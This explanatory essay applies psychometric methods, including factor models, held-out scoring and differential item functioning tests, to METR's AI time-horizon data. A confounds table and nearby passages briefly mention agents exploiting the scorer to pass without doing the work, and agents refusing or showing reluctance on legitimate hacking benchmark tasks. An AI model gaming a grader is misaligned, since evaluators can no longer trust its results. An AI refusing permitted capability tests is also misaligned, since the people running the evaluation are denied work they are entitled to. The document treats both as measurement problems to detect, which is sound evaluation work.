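Bifactor models may also fit better than other models because they tend to fit noise, according to the abstract of Constantinou and Fonagy (2019) on ScienceGate's *explained common variance* page. How well a model predicts new results is a better test of whether the extra factors are real.

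### A ladder of models for time horizons

Horizon data allow a more direct test because they express differences between domains in a common unit, human time. The following models all use METR's equation, with slope β, but h is now the agent's horizon in the task's domain. They differ in how they relate this domain horizon to the agent's general ability θ.

| Step | log₂ h for agent j in domain d | Addition | Abilities per agent |
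|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ_j | None: human time alone sets difficulty | One |
| 1 | θ_j − c_d | A difficulty shift for each domain | One |
| 2 | m_d θ_j − c_d | A slope for each domain | One |
| 3 | m_d θ_j − c_d + δ_jd | A deviation for each agent in each domain | Several |

**Step 0** is the pooled fit with a shared slope. An agent has the same horizon in every domain.

**Step 1** allows an hour of work to be harder in one domain than another, by the same amount for every agent. For example, if every agent's computer-use horizon is 60 times shorter than its software horizon, c_d for computer use is log₂ 60, or about 5.9 doublings.

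**Step 2** allows horizons to grow at different rates in different domains as general ability rises. Software is the reference domain, with m set to 1 and c to 0. If m is 1/3 for computer use, a model whose horizon is eight times another's in software has a horizon twice as long as the other's in computer use. Step 2 also gives each domain its own β, because success may fall off more sharply with task length in some domains than in others.

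**Step 3** gives each agent a separate deviation δ in each domain, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ. An agent with a δ of 1 in cybersecurity has twice the cybersecurity horizon that its general ability predicts, and one with a δ of −1 has half.

Only step 3 adds abilities. As long as every m_d is positive, the agents rank in the same order in every domain under the first three models. This would also be true with an increasing curve instead of the straight line in step 2, so researchers should allow for a curve before attributing the remaining errors to extra abilities. If all the agents of middling ability have positive deviations in a domain and the strongest and weakest have negative ones, the conversion function probably has the wrong shape.

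Because δ is measured in doublings of human time, a deviation of τ changes the horizon by a factor of 2^τ. Domain horizons typically differ from the prediction by a factor of 1.4 when τ is 0.5, and by a factor of two when τ is 1. If the deviations follow a normal distribution and τ is 1, about two-thirds of domain horizons are between half and twice the prediction, and about 95% are between a quarter and four times. At the rate METR originally reported, one doubling every seven months, a τ of 1 corresponds to about seven months of progress.

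The value of τ also determines how often the ranking of agents changes between domains. If agent A has twice the general horizon of agent B and τ is 1, B has the longer horizon in about 24% of domains. If A's general horizon is eight times as long, B has the longer horizon in less than 2% of domains. These figures assume that m_d is 1 and that deviations are independent.

Fitting each domain separately and comparing the horizons would overstate τ, because noise adds to the differences between them. In METR's January 2026 results, GPT-5's confidence interval ran from 117 to 480 minutes, which implies a standard error of about half a doubling. With a quarter of the tasks, the standard error would be about a full doubling, so noise alone could make a domain's horizon look off by a factor of two. Some of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects all agents alike, but the rest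 has to be subtracted. If the deviations have an observed standard deviation of 1.25 doublings and noise accounts for 1, τ is √(1.25² − 1²) = 0.75. Fitting all agents and domains together makes this correction as part of the estimation.

### Comparing the steps on held-out results

Each step adds parameters, so the model will fit the existing results at least as well as the one before, even if the additions are worthless. It is more useful to compare how well the models predict results left out of the fitting. Nguyen and Fithian score these predictions with proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best average score when they report the true probabilities. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).

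Leaving out random runs is too easy a test. An agent's repeated runs on a task mostly have the same outcome, so the remaining runs usually predict the missing one. A model that only memorised each agent's record on each task would score very well without representing ability.

A harder test leaves out all of one agent's results in one domain (an agent-domain cell). For example, the analyst hides an agent's cybersecurity results, estimates its general ability from its results in the other domains, and estimates the shift and slope for cybersecurity from other agents' results. If step 1 predicts the hidden results better than step 0, that would show that cybersecurity tasks are easier or harder than expected from the time they take humans. A further improvement from step 2 would show that horizons grow at a different rate in cybersecurity than in other domains.

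Step 3 has little advantage over step 2 in this test. Without any cybersecurity results for the agent, the best guess for its cybersecurity deviation is zero, so both steps predict the same horizon. The sizes of the errors are more informative. If the predicted domain horizons miss by more than noise can explain, the excess is an estimate of τ. Step 3 can also score better if the analyst assesses each cell's results together, because it allows for an agent doing better or worse than expected across the whole domain.

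Leaving out task families tests the deviations more directly. Nguyen and Fithian divide METR's 79 families into five groups, fit their models to four of them and predict the fifth, repeating this for every group. To test for a cybersecurity ability, an analyst could estimate an agent's deviation from its results on half of the cybersecurity families, then predict its results on the other half, using other agents' results to estimate how difficult those tasks are. If step 3 then predicts better than step 2, the agent's strength extends to dissimilar tasks in the same domain.

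Accounting for even a large deviation from the predicted horizon improves the score only slightly. At a slope of 0.6, an agent with a horizon twice as long as predicted has a 65% chance of success on tasks where the predicted chance is 50%. Knowing this improves the expected Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.23. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar problem when they compared conversion functions. For most individual agents, the confidence interval for the improvement included zero, and the evidence accumulated only when they pooled the agents. They treated each family as one unit when calculating these intervals.

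### How one ability can look like several

Differences in difficulty can create false factors when results are recorded as successes or failures. Suppose one ability ranks 20 agents perfectly. The best 18 solve an easy task and the best two solve a hard one. The correlation between the two tasks is only 0.11, even though only that ability affects the results. Two hard tasks solved by the same two agents have a correlation of 1. Ordinary factor analysis may therefore group the easy tasks under one factor and the hard tasks under another. If the cybersecurity tasks in a suite are mostly short and the research tasks mostly long, the false factors will look like domains. Models of the chance of success, including all four steps of the ladder, avoid this by taking difficulty into account.

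Differences in task length between domains also cause problems for the ladder. The seven RE-Bench problems all count as eight-hour tasks, so they can't be used by themselves to measure how difficulty changes with human time in AI research. When the task lengths in two domains barely overlap, it is also hard to tell whether one domain is harder at a given length or whether a single function converting human time to difficulty bends. An error on either point would not by itself imply a second ability, but it would make an agent's deviations harder to estimate.

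Similar tasks within a family can also produce false abilities. Suppose an agent's deviation for each family has a standard deviation of one doubling and is unrelated from one family to the next. The average of these deviations then has a standard deviation of about a third of a doubling in a domain with nine equally informative families, but a full doubling in a domain with only one. Every step of the ladder should therefore include a deviation for each agent in each family, so that τ reflects only strengths that extend across families. A separate test, for differential item functioning (DIF), checks whether single families favour certain agents.

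Successive versions of a model often share training data and methods, so they may also share an unusual strength. If five of 26 agents are versions of one model that is good at cybersecurity, they look like five independent confirmations of a separate cybersecurity ability, even though they largely repeat the same evidence. One remedy is to leave out all versions of a model together when testing predictions, and to resample whole groups of related models when calculating confidence intervals.

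### How several abilities can look like one

A trend over time makes the first factor larger. If software and cybersecurity horizons each have a correlation of 0.95 with release date and a correlation of 0.93 with each other, the correlation between them after adjusting for release date is only

(0.93 − 0.95²) / (1 − 0.95²) = 0.28

Most of the apparent agreement arises because newer agents are better at both. Holzinger and Swineford had a similar problem with people of different ages, so they removed the effect of age from their correlations before looking for factors. Kearns argues that scale predicts language models' performance so strongly that the dominant factor in their benchmark scores effectively measures model size.

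The adjustment is suitable for choosing between agents released at about the same time, but not for charting long-run progress, because such a chart is meant to show the trend. The deviations in step 3 might also follow release date if developers had changed what they train for, so this is worth checking.

Filling in missing scores can also hide extra abilities. Many collections of benchmark results have gaps because nobody ran every model on every benchmark. If an analyst fills a gap with the prediction of a one-ability model, the new entry fits that model perfectly. If such predictions make up a third of the table, they reduce the average squared residual by about a third without any new evidence. Filling gaps with each column's average instead gives strong and weak agents the same score, which usually weakens the correlations. An analyst can fit the models in the ladder to whatever runs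 exist, without filling in any scores.

Tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails provide no information about how agents differ. Their correlations with other tasks are undefined, so factor analysis can't include them. The ladder can include them, because human time still gives an estimate of their difficulty, but they provide little information about an agent's deviation. If the strongest agents solve nearly every cybersecurity task, the results won't show a real difference between their cybersecurity abilities. A small τ is informative only if each domain has tasks that some agents solve and others fail.

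## How can one tell whether a task family favours certain agents?

A task family favours a group of agents if they succeed at it more often than other agents of the same overall ability. Exam writers call this differential item functioning (DIF), and they have checked school tests for it for decades. Suppose a mathematics exam has a question about cricket scores. Pupils who follow cricket may get it right more often than pupils who don't, even if the two groups do equally well on the rest of the exam. The question then measures knowledge of cricket as well as mathematics.

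Two groups can differ in average ability without any DIF. If one school teaches mathematics better than another, its pupils will do better on most questions, even if nothing is wrong with the questions. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish this kind of difference, called impact, from DIF, and point out the need to "compare the comparable". For an exam, that means comparing pupils of equal ability.

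In a DIF test, agents could be grouped by developer, release period, scaffold (the software that turns a model into an agent), or whether they use a reasoning model. The items are tasks, usually bundled by family or domain because each task has only a few runs. The last statistical model in the ladder included a separate deviation for every agent in each domain. A DIF test estimates one deviation for a whole group, which takes less data, but the analyst has to choose the groups in advance.

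### The logistic-regression test

One way to test for DIF is to predict success from ability and then check whether knowing an agent's group improves the prediction:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + βθ + γG + δθG

Here p is the chance of success, θ is the agent's ability, and G is 1 for agents in group X and 0 for those in group Y. α depends on how easy the task is, and β is the effect of ability. *A Handbook on the Theory and Methods of Differential Item Functioning (DIF)* (Zumbo, 1999) presents logistic regression as a common framework for such tests.

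The two remaining numbers, γ and δ, describe the DIF. If only γ differs from zero, the DIF is uniform, so one group has the advantage at every level of ability. If δ differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform, so the size of the advantage depends on ability. The *diflogistic* command in the statistics package Stata tests for both.

Suppose θ is the number of doublings by which an agent's horizon exceeds that of a middling agent, γ is −0.8 and δ is 0.4. Among agents two doublings below the middling agent, group X's log-odds of success are 1.6 lower than group Y's. Among agents two doublings above it, the two groups do equally well, and at longer horizons group X does better.

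### The Mantel-Haenszel test

In the Mantel-Haenszel test, the analyst sorts agents into bands of similar ability, compares the groups within each band, and combines the comparisons. This does not require fitting a curve. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the test in 1959 for medical studies, and Holland and Thayer (1986) applied it to exam questions in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*.

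In this invented example, two groups of agents attempt the same cybersecurity tasks, with 50 runs per group in each band:

| Ability band | Group X successes | Group Y successes | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 18 | 0.44 |
| Middle | 20 | 30 | 0.44 |
| High | 33 | 41 | 0.43 |

The odds ratio is X's odds of success divided by Y's. In the middle band, X has 20 successes to 30 failures and Y has 30 to 20, so the ratio is (20/30)/(30/20) = 0.44. The test combines the bands into a common odds ratio:

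OR = Σ(A_s D_s / N_s) / Σ(B_s C_s / N_s)

In band s, A_s and B_s are X's successes and failures, C_s and D_s are Y's, and N_s is the total number of runs. The numerator is (10 × 32 + 20 × 20 + 33 × 9)/100 = 10.17 and the denominator is (40 × 18 + 30 × 30 + 17 × 41)/100 = 23.17. Their ratio is about 0.44.

The natural logarithm of 0.44 is −0.82, so group X's log-odds of success are 0.82 lower than those of equally able agents in group Y. The Educational Testing Service, an American exam company, treats gaps below about 0.43 as negligible. If each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by 0.6, a gap of 0.82 equals 1.37 doublings, or a factor of about 2.6 in human time. A one-hour cybersecurity task is therefore about as hard for group X as a task of 2 hours and 36 minutes is for group Y.

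The bands are essential because comparing overall success rates can give the opposite result. Suppose group X has 10 runs in the low band, 40 in the middle and 100 in the high, while group Y has 100, 40 and 10. With the same success rates within bands as before, X would succeed in 56% of its runs and Y in 45%, even though X does worse in every band.

Stata's manual describes the Mantel-Haenszel test as formally a test of uniform DIF, though it can sometimes detect non-uniform DIF. If the odds ratio were 0.5 in the low band and 2 in the high band, the opposite effects could cancel out and the test could miss them. Wide bands also match agents only roughly, so if Y's agents tend to be near the top of each band and X's near the bottom, the remaining difference in ability looks like DIF.

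### Repeated runs are not independent

If the 300 runs in the example were independent, the log-odds gap of 0.82 would have a standard error of about 0.26. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in effective task length would run from a factor of 1.4 to 4.6, so chance would be unlikely to explain the gap.

But in METR's data, an agent's repeated runs on one task usually all succeed or all fail. Suppose the 50 runs in each cell of the example consist of five runs for each of ten agent-task pairs. If all five runs in a pair always had the same outcome, each cell would contain only ten independent results. The standard error would grow by a factor of √5 to 0.57, and the interval for the log-odds gap would run from −0.30 to 1.95, which includes zero.

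The analyst should therefore resample whole tasks or families to get the error bars, as METR does for its horizons. Both groups attempt the same tasks, so the effect of a task that is hard for everyone largely cancels out. But a family that particularly suits group Y still affects the gap, and if the example contained only three families, one could produce most of it.

### Testing bundles of tasks against anchors

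A single task has so few runs that only very large DIF would be detectable. SIBTEST, which Robin Shealy and William Stout published in 1993, can test a bundle of tasks. It compares the average number of bundle tasks that the two groups complete at each level of a matching score, then averages these differences over the levels. If X is 5 percentage points behind on each of nine tasks, it completes 0.45 fewer tasks in the bundle on average. This gap is nine times the gap on one task, but the noise is only three times as large if the tasks are otherwise independent, so the gap is easier to detect. However, if a bundle mixes tasks that favour X with tasks that favour Y, the effects can cancel.

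The analyst matches agents by their scores on anchor tasks, assuming that those tasks are free of differential item functioning (DIF). For example, to find out whether cybersecurity tasks favour a group, one might match agents on their software results and then test whether one group is worse at cybersecurity than its software ability predicts.

Matching on the whole suite is simpler, but the suspect tasks then affect the score used for matching. Suppose half of a suite's tasks act as if they were four times longer (two doublings) for group X, and the rest are equally hard for both groups. If both halves have equal weight, X's agents have overall horizons one doubling shorter than their ability on the unaffected tasks would suggest. The analyst will match them with Y agents who are one doubling weaker on the unaffected tasks. The affected half will then appear to favour Y, and the unaffected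 half X, by one doubling each. The analyst can't tell from the results which half is sound, so choosing anchors partly means deciding which ability to treat as the standard.

A common remedy, called purification, is to remove tasks with high DIF from the anchors, estimate ability again and repeat. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did this for three rounds on five language-model benchmarks, each time keeping the half of the questions with the least DIF. Purification works best when only a few tasks have DIF. If most tasks favour one group, they shift the matching score so much that the analyst may discard the tasks that favour neither group.

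Noise in the matching score can also create false DIF. If group Y is stronger on average, a Y agent with a low score is more likely to have been unlucky than an X agent with the same score, so Y agents will tend to do better than matched X agents on the tested tasks. SIBTEST includes a correction for this. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, recounts a proof by Holland and Thayer that, with a suitable matching score, the Mantel-Haenszel test should show no DIF for a question that works the same way in both groups. However, the proof assumes the Rasch model, in which all questions have the same slope.

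### When DIF reveals a second ability

Ackerman and Ma (2025), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, explain how a second ability can produce DIF, an argument that Ackerman and others developed around 1990. It does so only if the task draws on the second ability and agents with the same main ability differ in it, on average, between groups. In the compensatory model, the log-odds of success are a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b, where θ₁ is the main ability, θ₂ is the second, a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the task draws on each, and b reflects the task's difficulty. If agents with equal θ₁ have an average θ₂ that is lower by Δ in group X, X's log-odds are lower by about a₂Δ.

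Ackerman and Ma give the example of mathematics problems written as short stories. For ten-year-olds who struggle to read them, the answers depend on both reading and mathematics. A year later, when all the pupils can read the stories easily, their scores differ mostly because of mathematical skill. Similarly, older agents' scores on a hacking task with a very long log file might differ partly because some handle long inputs better than others, while newer agents can all handle the file.

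Finding no DIF therefore does not establish a single ability. If every developer has the same proportions of models that are good and bad at cybersecurity for their overall level, a comparison of developers will find no DIF. The second ability would still show up in the deviations of individual agents in the ladder.

In school testing, the second ability is often one the exam was not meant to measure, but not always. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 English and mathematics questions, and found that many of the words linked to DIF came from minor topics that the exams included on purpose. METR's suite also includes cybersecurity on purpose. If group X really is worse at cybersecurity, the tasks are not faulty, but a single horizon does not show the weakness.

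If a second ability is the cause, the gap should appear in dissimilar families and shrink when the analyst matches agents on both abilities instead of one. Neither result is conclusive, because Ackerman and Ma also show that groups with identical abilities can produce DIF by solving problems in different ways. For example, one developer's agents might usually write a script for a task that another's work through by hand, and some families will suit one approach better.

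### Other causes of DIF

Several problems could make group X look worse at cybersecurity than it is, or make Y look better:

| Cause | Likely signs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Training on similar tasks | Y's lead is largest on published tasks | Write new, private tasks of the same kind and length |
| Refusals | X's agents decline the request or stop early | Count refusals separately and rerun with a version that does not refuse |
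| Scaffold faults | Tools crash or misread commands in X's runs | Run both groups' models in both scaffolds |
| Token limits | X's runs reach the cap on text, mostly in long tasks | Raise the cap and see whether the gap shrinks |
| Exploiting the scorer | Y's agents pass without doing the work | Read successful runs and score them again with hidden checks |

The effect of training on similar tasks is the hardest to separate from ability, because models also acquire abilities through training. If Y's lead disappears on new tasks that differ only in detail, its agents had probably memorised the old ones. If the lead remains on new tasks but only in a familiar format, such as hacking competitions, Y's agents have a narrow skill. A lead on very different security work would be good evidence of a cybersecurity ability.

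Refusals should also produce a different pattern across the ability bands than a second ability would. Suppose X's agents refuse a third of the cybersecurity tasks and otherwise do as well as Y's. Their success rates in the three bands would be 24%, 40% and 55%, and the odds ratios would be 0.56, 0.44 and 0.26. A constant refusal rate produces non-uniform DIF, with the largest gap among the strongest agents, because they would otherwise have succeeded most often. The worked example has nearly the same odds ratio in every band, which fits a uniform weakness better. But with 50 runs per cell, chance could easily make one pattern look like the other, so reading the transcripts is a better check.

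### DIF studies of language models

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested for DIF between developers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that models are supposed to refuse. They used results for 398 requests and 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into three bands by ability, meaning their tendency to refuse such requests, then ran the Mantel-Haenszel test, with logistic regression as a check.

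The 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models had similar average pass rates, 87% and 89%, but the Mantel-Haenszel test found DIF between them in 13 requests and the logistic test in 17. The closed and open-weight models had very different pass rates, 78% and 51%, but no request showed DIF between them. To set a strict cut-off, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 tables without DIF and recorded the largest gap in each. When they judged each request separately at the 5% level, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 94 requests between OpenAI and Anthropic, where chance alone would produce about 20.

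Most of the DIF disappeared when Stewart and colleagues estimated separate refusal abilities for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. One request still showed DIF in the Mantel-Haenszel test, and two did in the logistic test. A statistical model with these three abilities also predicted held-out results better than the best one-ability model. They suggest that copyright requests differ from the others because an AI model's response depends mostly on which texts it has memorised.

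These results are what we would expect from Ackerman's argument if a single score had mixed several abilities. But they could also arise because the separate ability estimates come from the same requests that Stewart and colleagues then test, so the estimates can absorb real differences between developers. The original DIF may also be overstated, because models from one developer share training methods and are not independent.

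When they divided the requests by subject instead, cybercrime had the most remaining DIF, with two requests affected in one test and four in the other. Models from different developers may therefore refuse different hacking requests, even when they are equally likely to refuse such requests overall. This makes refusals a serious rival explanation for DIF when agents are tested on cybersecurity tasks. But HarmBench consists of plainly harmful requests, so it gives little idea of how often agents would refuse the tasks in a capability test.

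Zheng and Yang worked with far more models, between 1,823 and 5,000 per benchmark. They grouped the models by the line they derive from, such as Qwen or Llama, and allowed for between 8 and 128 dimensions of ability before looking for DIF. They also split the accounts that uploaded the models in half and estimated the DIF in each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.31 to 0.59, so the DIF was not just noise.

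Scoring the models only on low-DIF questions barely changed the overall rankings. But when two models from different lines had scores within one percentage point of each other, they changed order 31% to 47% of the time in four of the five benchmarks. These rates were 17 to 29 percentage points higher than for equally large random selections of questions. No line of models gained consistently across benchmarks, and a comparison of 250 high-DIF questions with similar low-DIF ones found no type of content that explained the difference. Because Zheng and Yang had already allowed for so many dimensions, they were measuring mostly narrow peculiarities, which matter for close comparisons but reveal little about broad abilities.

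*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests for DIF between languages instead of between models. On average, 48% of the questions in MGSM (school mathematics problems) and 32% of those in MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) showed DIF relative to English. Translation can therefore change how hard a question is for language models relative to other questions in the test. A new scaffold or computer environment might do the same to an agent's task.

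No DIF study of time-horizon data appears to have been published, and METR's data could support only a rough one. Suppose an analyst splits the 26 agents in Nguyen and Fithian's data into two groups of 13, and agents' horizons on a task family vary around their overall horizons with a standard deviation of one doubling. The difference between the groups' average deviations then has a standard error of 0.39 doublings. With 79 families, about four would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance, and correcting for this raises the threshold to about 1.3 doublings, or a factor of 2.5. The gap in the worked example would barely exceed it. With few tasks per family and few runs per task, the real threshold would be higher.

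Testing four whole domains would be more practical. If each domain had nine equally informative families with independent deviations, the threshold would fall to about a third of a doubling, or a 25% difference in effective task length, ignoring noise in the runs. But if the 13 agents in a group were versions of only three or four models, the threshold would be about twice as high.

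## What do METR's own tasks show?

The METR tasks that are hard for one agent are mostly hard for the others, so one ability explains much of the pattern in their results. Nobody has shown whether it explains the whole pattern. The published analyses either average over domains or assume a single ability. Domains are also hard to compare in this suite because different kinds of task tend to have different lengths.

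### Agents share many of their successes and failures

Kwa and colleagues calculated each agent's success rate on every task, then correlated these rates between pairs of agents. The average correlation was about 0.73. Two agents that succeed and fail on exactly the same tasks would have a correlation of 1.

Part of this agreement comes from the wide range of task lengths. Nearly every agent since GPT-3.5 succeeds on the SWAA tasks, which take people a few seconds, and most fail the eight-hour RE-Bench problems. Suppose two agents passed all 66 SWAA tasks, failed all seven RE-Bench problems, and each passed a random half of the 97 HCAST tasks. Their results across all the tasks would still have a correlation of about 0.35, even though their HCAST results were unrelated.

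To remove the effect of length, Kwa and colleagues compared each success rate with the rate that the agent's horizon predicted:

excess = (observed rate − predicted rate) / predicted rate

The average correlation between agents fell from 0.71 in this version of the analysis to 0.38. It would have fallen to about zero if human time measured difficulty perfectly and one ability explained the results. Kwa and colleagues infer that something besides length makes some tasks easier or harder for agents in general. A one-ability model can allow for this by giving each task its own difficulty.

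Errors in the human times are one such cause, because a task whose length METR has overestimated will look easy for every agent. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some estimates are plainly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version.

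Timing errors are too small to explain all the scatter, though. In a one-ability model with a separate difficulty for each task, a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is about as hard as a typical task nearly five times as long, so the spread is about 2.2 doublings of task length. On METR's figures, errors in expert estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.5 doublings, which would account for a little under half of the variance. The error in a single timed attempt, about 1.1 doublings, would account for a quarter.

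A correlation of 0.38 is also consistent with differences between agents. If each agent's excess were the sum of a part shared by all agents and a part of its own, in the same proportions for every agent, the shared part would account for 38% of the variance and the agent's own part for 62%. That 62% would include luck and narrow peculiarities, as well as any special strength in cybersecurity or research.

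These percentages are rough because dividing by the predicted rate lets a few surprising successes affect them heavily. If an agent's predicted rate is 2% and it succeeds half the time, its excess is 24, whereas the lowest possible value is −1. Averaging over all pairs of agents would also hide a separate cybersecurity ability.

### Messy tasks are harder but improve at a similar rate

Real work is often messier than a benchmark task. The goal may be vague, the situation may change while the agent is working, or the agent may have no way to check its answer. Kwa and colleagues checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 such features and gave each task one point for every feature it had. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

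Among HCAST tasks of equal length, each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. But agents improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and cleaner groups.

A fixed shift in difficulty, like step 1 of the ladder of models, would produce this pattern. If messy work required a separate ability that had improved more slowly, the messier group should have fallen behind. The result is some evidence against a separate ability for messy work, at least within the range of METR's tasks.

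The comparison averages over many agents, so if one agent were unusually good at messy tasks and another from the same period unusually bad at them, the differences would cancel out. The suite also has very few short tasks with high messiness scores, and no task as messy as writing a research paper. The size of the messiness penalty is uncertain too, because Kwa and colleagues chose features they expected to cause trouble for current agents.

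Progress was less even across subjects. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks on which newer agents did much better than older ones often involved training machine learning models, reverse-engineering software or hacking competitions. One ability could explain this if horizons in these areas grow faster for every agent as general ability rises, as in step 2 of the ladder. Alternatively, developers may have begun to train agents for this kind of work. The comparison was qualitative, so it can't show which explanation is right.

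### Better models with one ability

Nguyen and Fithian improved on METR's fit without adding a second ability. Their first model only replaces METR's straight line with a curve, and their second also includes the shifts for families and tasks. Both predicted held-out task families better than the straight line did on all 12 measures, although some confidence intervals were wide.

Most of the improvement came from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. In that range, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty poorly. For the strongest agents, the three fits nearly coincide. The better scores are therefore evidence for a curved conversion function. The comparison doesn't test whether agents have one ability or several, because every model in it assigns each agent only one.

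The same is true of the close match between the abilities in Nguyen and Fithian's second model and METR's published horizons. Suppose half the tasks tested coding, half tested hacking, and agents had a separate ability for each. A one-ability model would give each agent roughly the average of the two. Two such models would agree closely even though both were wrong about the number of abilities.

Averaging the shifts for all the cybersecurity families would estimate the domain's difficulty shift. But it could not show that one agent is better at cybersecurity than another, since every agent gets the same shifts.

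Nguyen and Fithian's second model also allows for effects specific to each pairing of agent and task. If ability and difficulty together imply a chance of success p̃, the model draws the pairing's actual chance from a distribution with mean p̃ and variance

ρ p̃(1 − p̃)

where ρ is the same for all agents and tasks. If p̃ is 50% and ρ is 0.36, the actual chances have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A large ρ means that one ability and one difficulty leave out a good deal about individual pairings.

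However, the model assumes these effects are unrelated. If an agent does better than expected on ten cybersecurity tasks from ten different families, the model treats the results as ten separate coincidences. An analyst would have to group the effects by agent and domain to find out whether they form a pattern.

METR's original fit gives each agent its own slope as a second number, and METR has tested whether that number is useful. It hid each agent's results on one task family at a time, refitted the model and predicted the missing results. The predictions were best when all agents shared one slope, and they kept improving the harder METR pulled the separate slopes towards their average. The separate slopes therefore added more noise than information. This supports describing agents with one number as far as task length is concerned, but a slope cannot represent an agent's special strength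 in one domain.

### Domain and length are hard to separate

The three suites in the original study differ in both content and length. These are some of the average success rates that Kwa and colleagues report:

| Suite | Human time | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1–30 seconds | 65% | 95% | 98% | 100% | Not reported |
| HCAST | 1 minute–30 hours | 0% | 1% | 23% | 58% | 65% |
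| RE-Bench | 8 hours | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 40% |

Agents that differ much on SWAA score almost nothing on HCAST, and those that differ on HCAST have nearly perfect scores on SWAA. No group of agents has varied scores on both suites, so it is impossible to check whether the two suites would rank agents in the same order. METR's data would look the same if the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 came from a different ability than the progress from GPT-4 to o3.

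Success also drops abruptly between the longest SWAA tasks and the shortest HCAST tasks. The format changes at the same point, from choosing an answer or filling in a blank to using tools over many steps. The drop could come from a shift in difficulty that affects all agents equally, or from a separate ability to carry out a series of actions. The suites also leave a gap in length, because most SWAA tasks take people 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes.

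Differences in timing are unlikely to explain the drop. METR's timer for SWAA started after people had read the general instructions. In HCAST tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The work itself therefore took less time than the recorded human times, which should make these tasks easier for agents.

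The drop matters mainly for the long-run trend. According to METR, leaving out SWAA changes its time horizon results by less than 10%. The longest tasks matter more for recent agents, and they raise a similar problem. In the original suite, 14 tasks were rated at eight hours or more, and half of them were RE-Bench problems. An agent that failed these might have been weak at machine learning research or unable to sustain eight hours' worth of work.

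The original suite also had only 14 tasks in the middle of the range, taking people between one and four hours, and HCAST's tasks of about this length are mostly hacking competitions and machine learning problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in around 60% of its attempts on tasks of one to two hours but in none of its attempts on tasks of two to four hours. The longer group had only about six tasks, most of them from hacking competitions, so the model's horizon of about an hour may partly reflect a weakness at hacking, or a reluctance to do it. A developer could also lengthen its agents' measured horizons considerably by training them on just hacking competitions and machine learning problems.

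The current suite has more long tasks, but its 228 tasks still have to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons, often a factor of two in either direction. It also notes that the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the result.

### Signs that some agents are uneven

A few results suggest that agents have different strengths. For example, the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HCAST (46% vs. 58%) but higher on RE-Bench (11% vs. 4%). This could happen if the suites tested different abilities, but the RE-Bench difference could easily be chance. With eight runs on each of seven problems, the RE-Bench scores represent about six and two successes out of 56. Even if all the runs were independent, the difference of 7 percentage points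 would have a standard error of about 5 points.

o3 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7 points on HCAST and by 36 on RE-Bench. One ability can still explain this difference if success on RE-Bench rises steeply once an agent is good enough at research. The 36-point lead could also come entirely from two or three of RE-Bench's seven problems.

METR recalculated its agents' horizons without the 34 publicly available tasks, which include all five RE-Bench problems in the current suite. Most horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Removing the RE-Bench problems caused nearly all of that drop. On the four RE-Bench problems that Claude Opus 4.5 had not mastered, it succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time.

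Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench problems. METR notes that these problems involve optimising something, such as the speed of a program, and that Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at optimisation in general. This looks like a strength in one type of task that is not visible in a single time horizon.

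But RE-Bench may be easier than other eight-hour tasks for any sufficiently strong agent, and Opus 4.6 may have been among the first to reach that level. If so, other agents with similar results on the rest of the suite should also do well on RE-Bench. If some of them do not, Opus 4.6 probably has a special strength on these tasks. METR itself infers only that a handful of tasks can greatly affect one agent's horizon.

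The change to the larger suite in January 2026 also raised some agents' horizons more than others'. Among the five recent models for which METR published horizons on both versions, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 gained 29% and 55%, while the three Anthropic models gained between 7% and 18%. The new tasks might have suited OpenAI's models better, but the two OpenAI models would have the two largest gains one time in ten by chance. METR also changed the software that runs its evaluations, although its tests suggest this had a relatively small effect.

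### A test that the public data would allow

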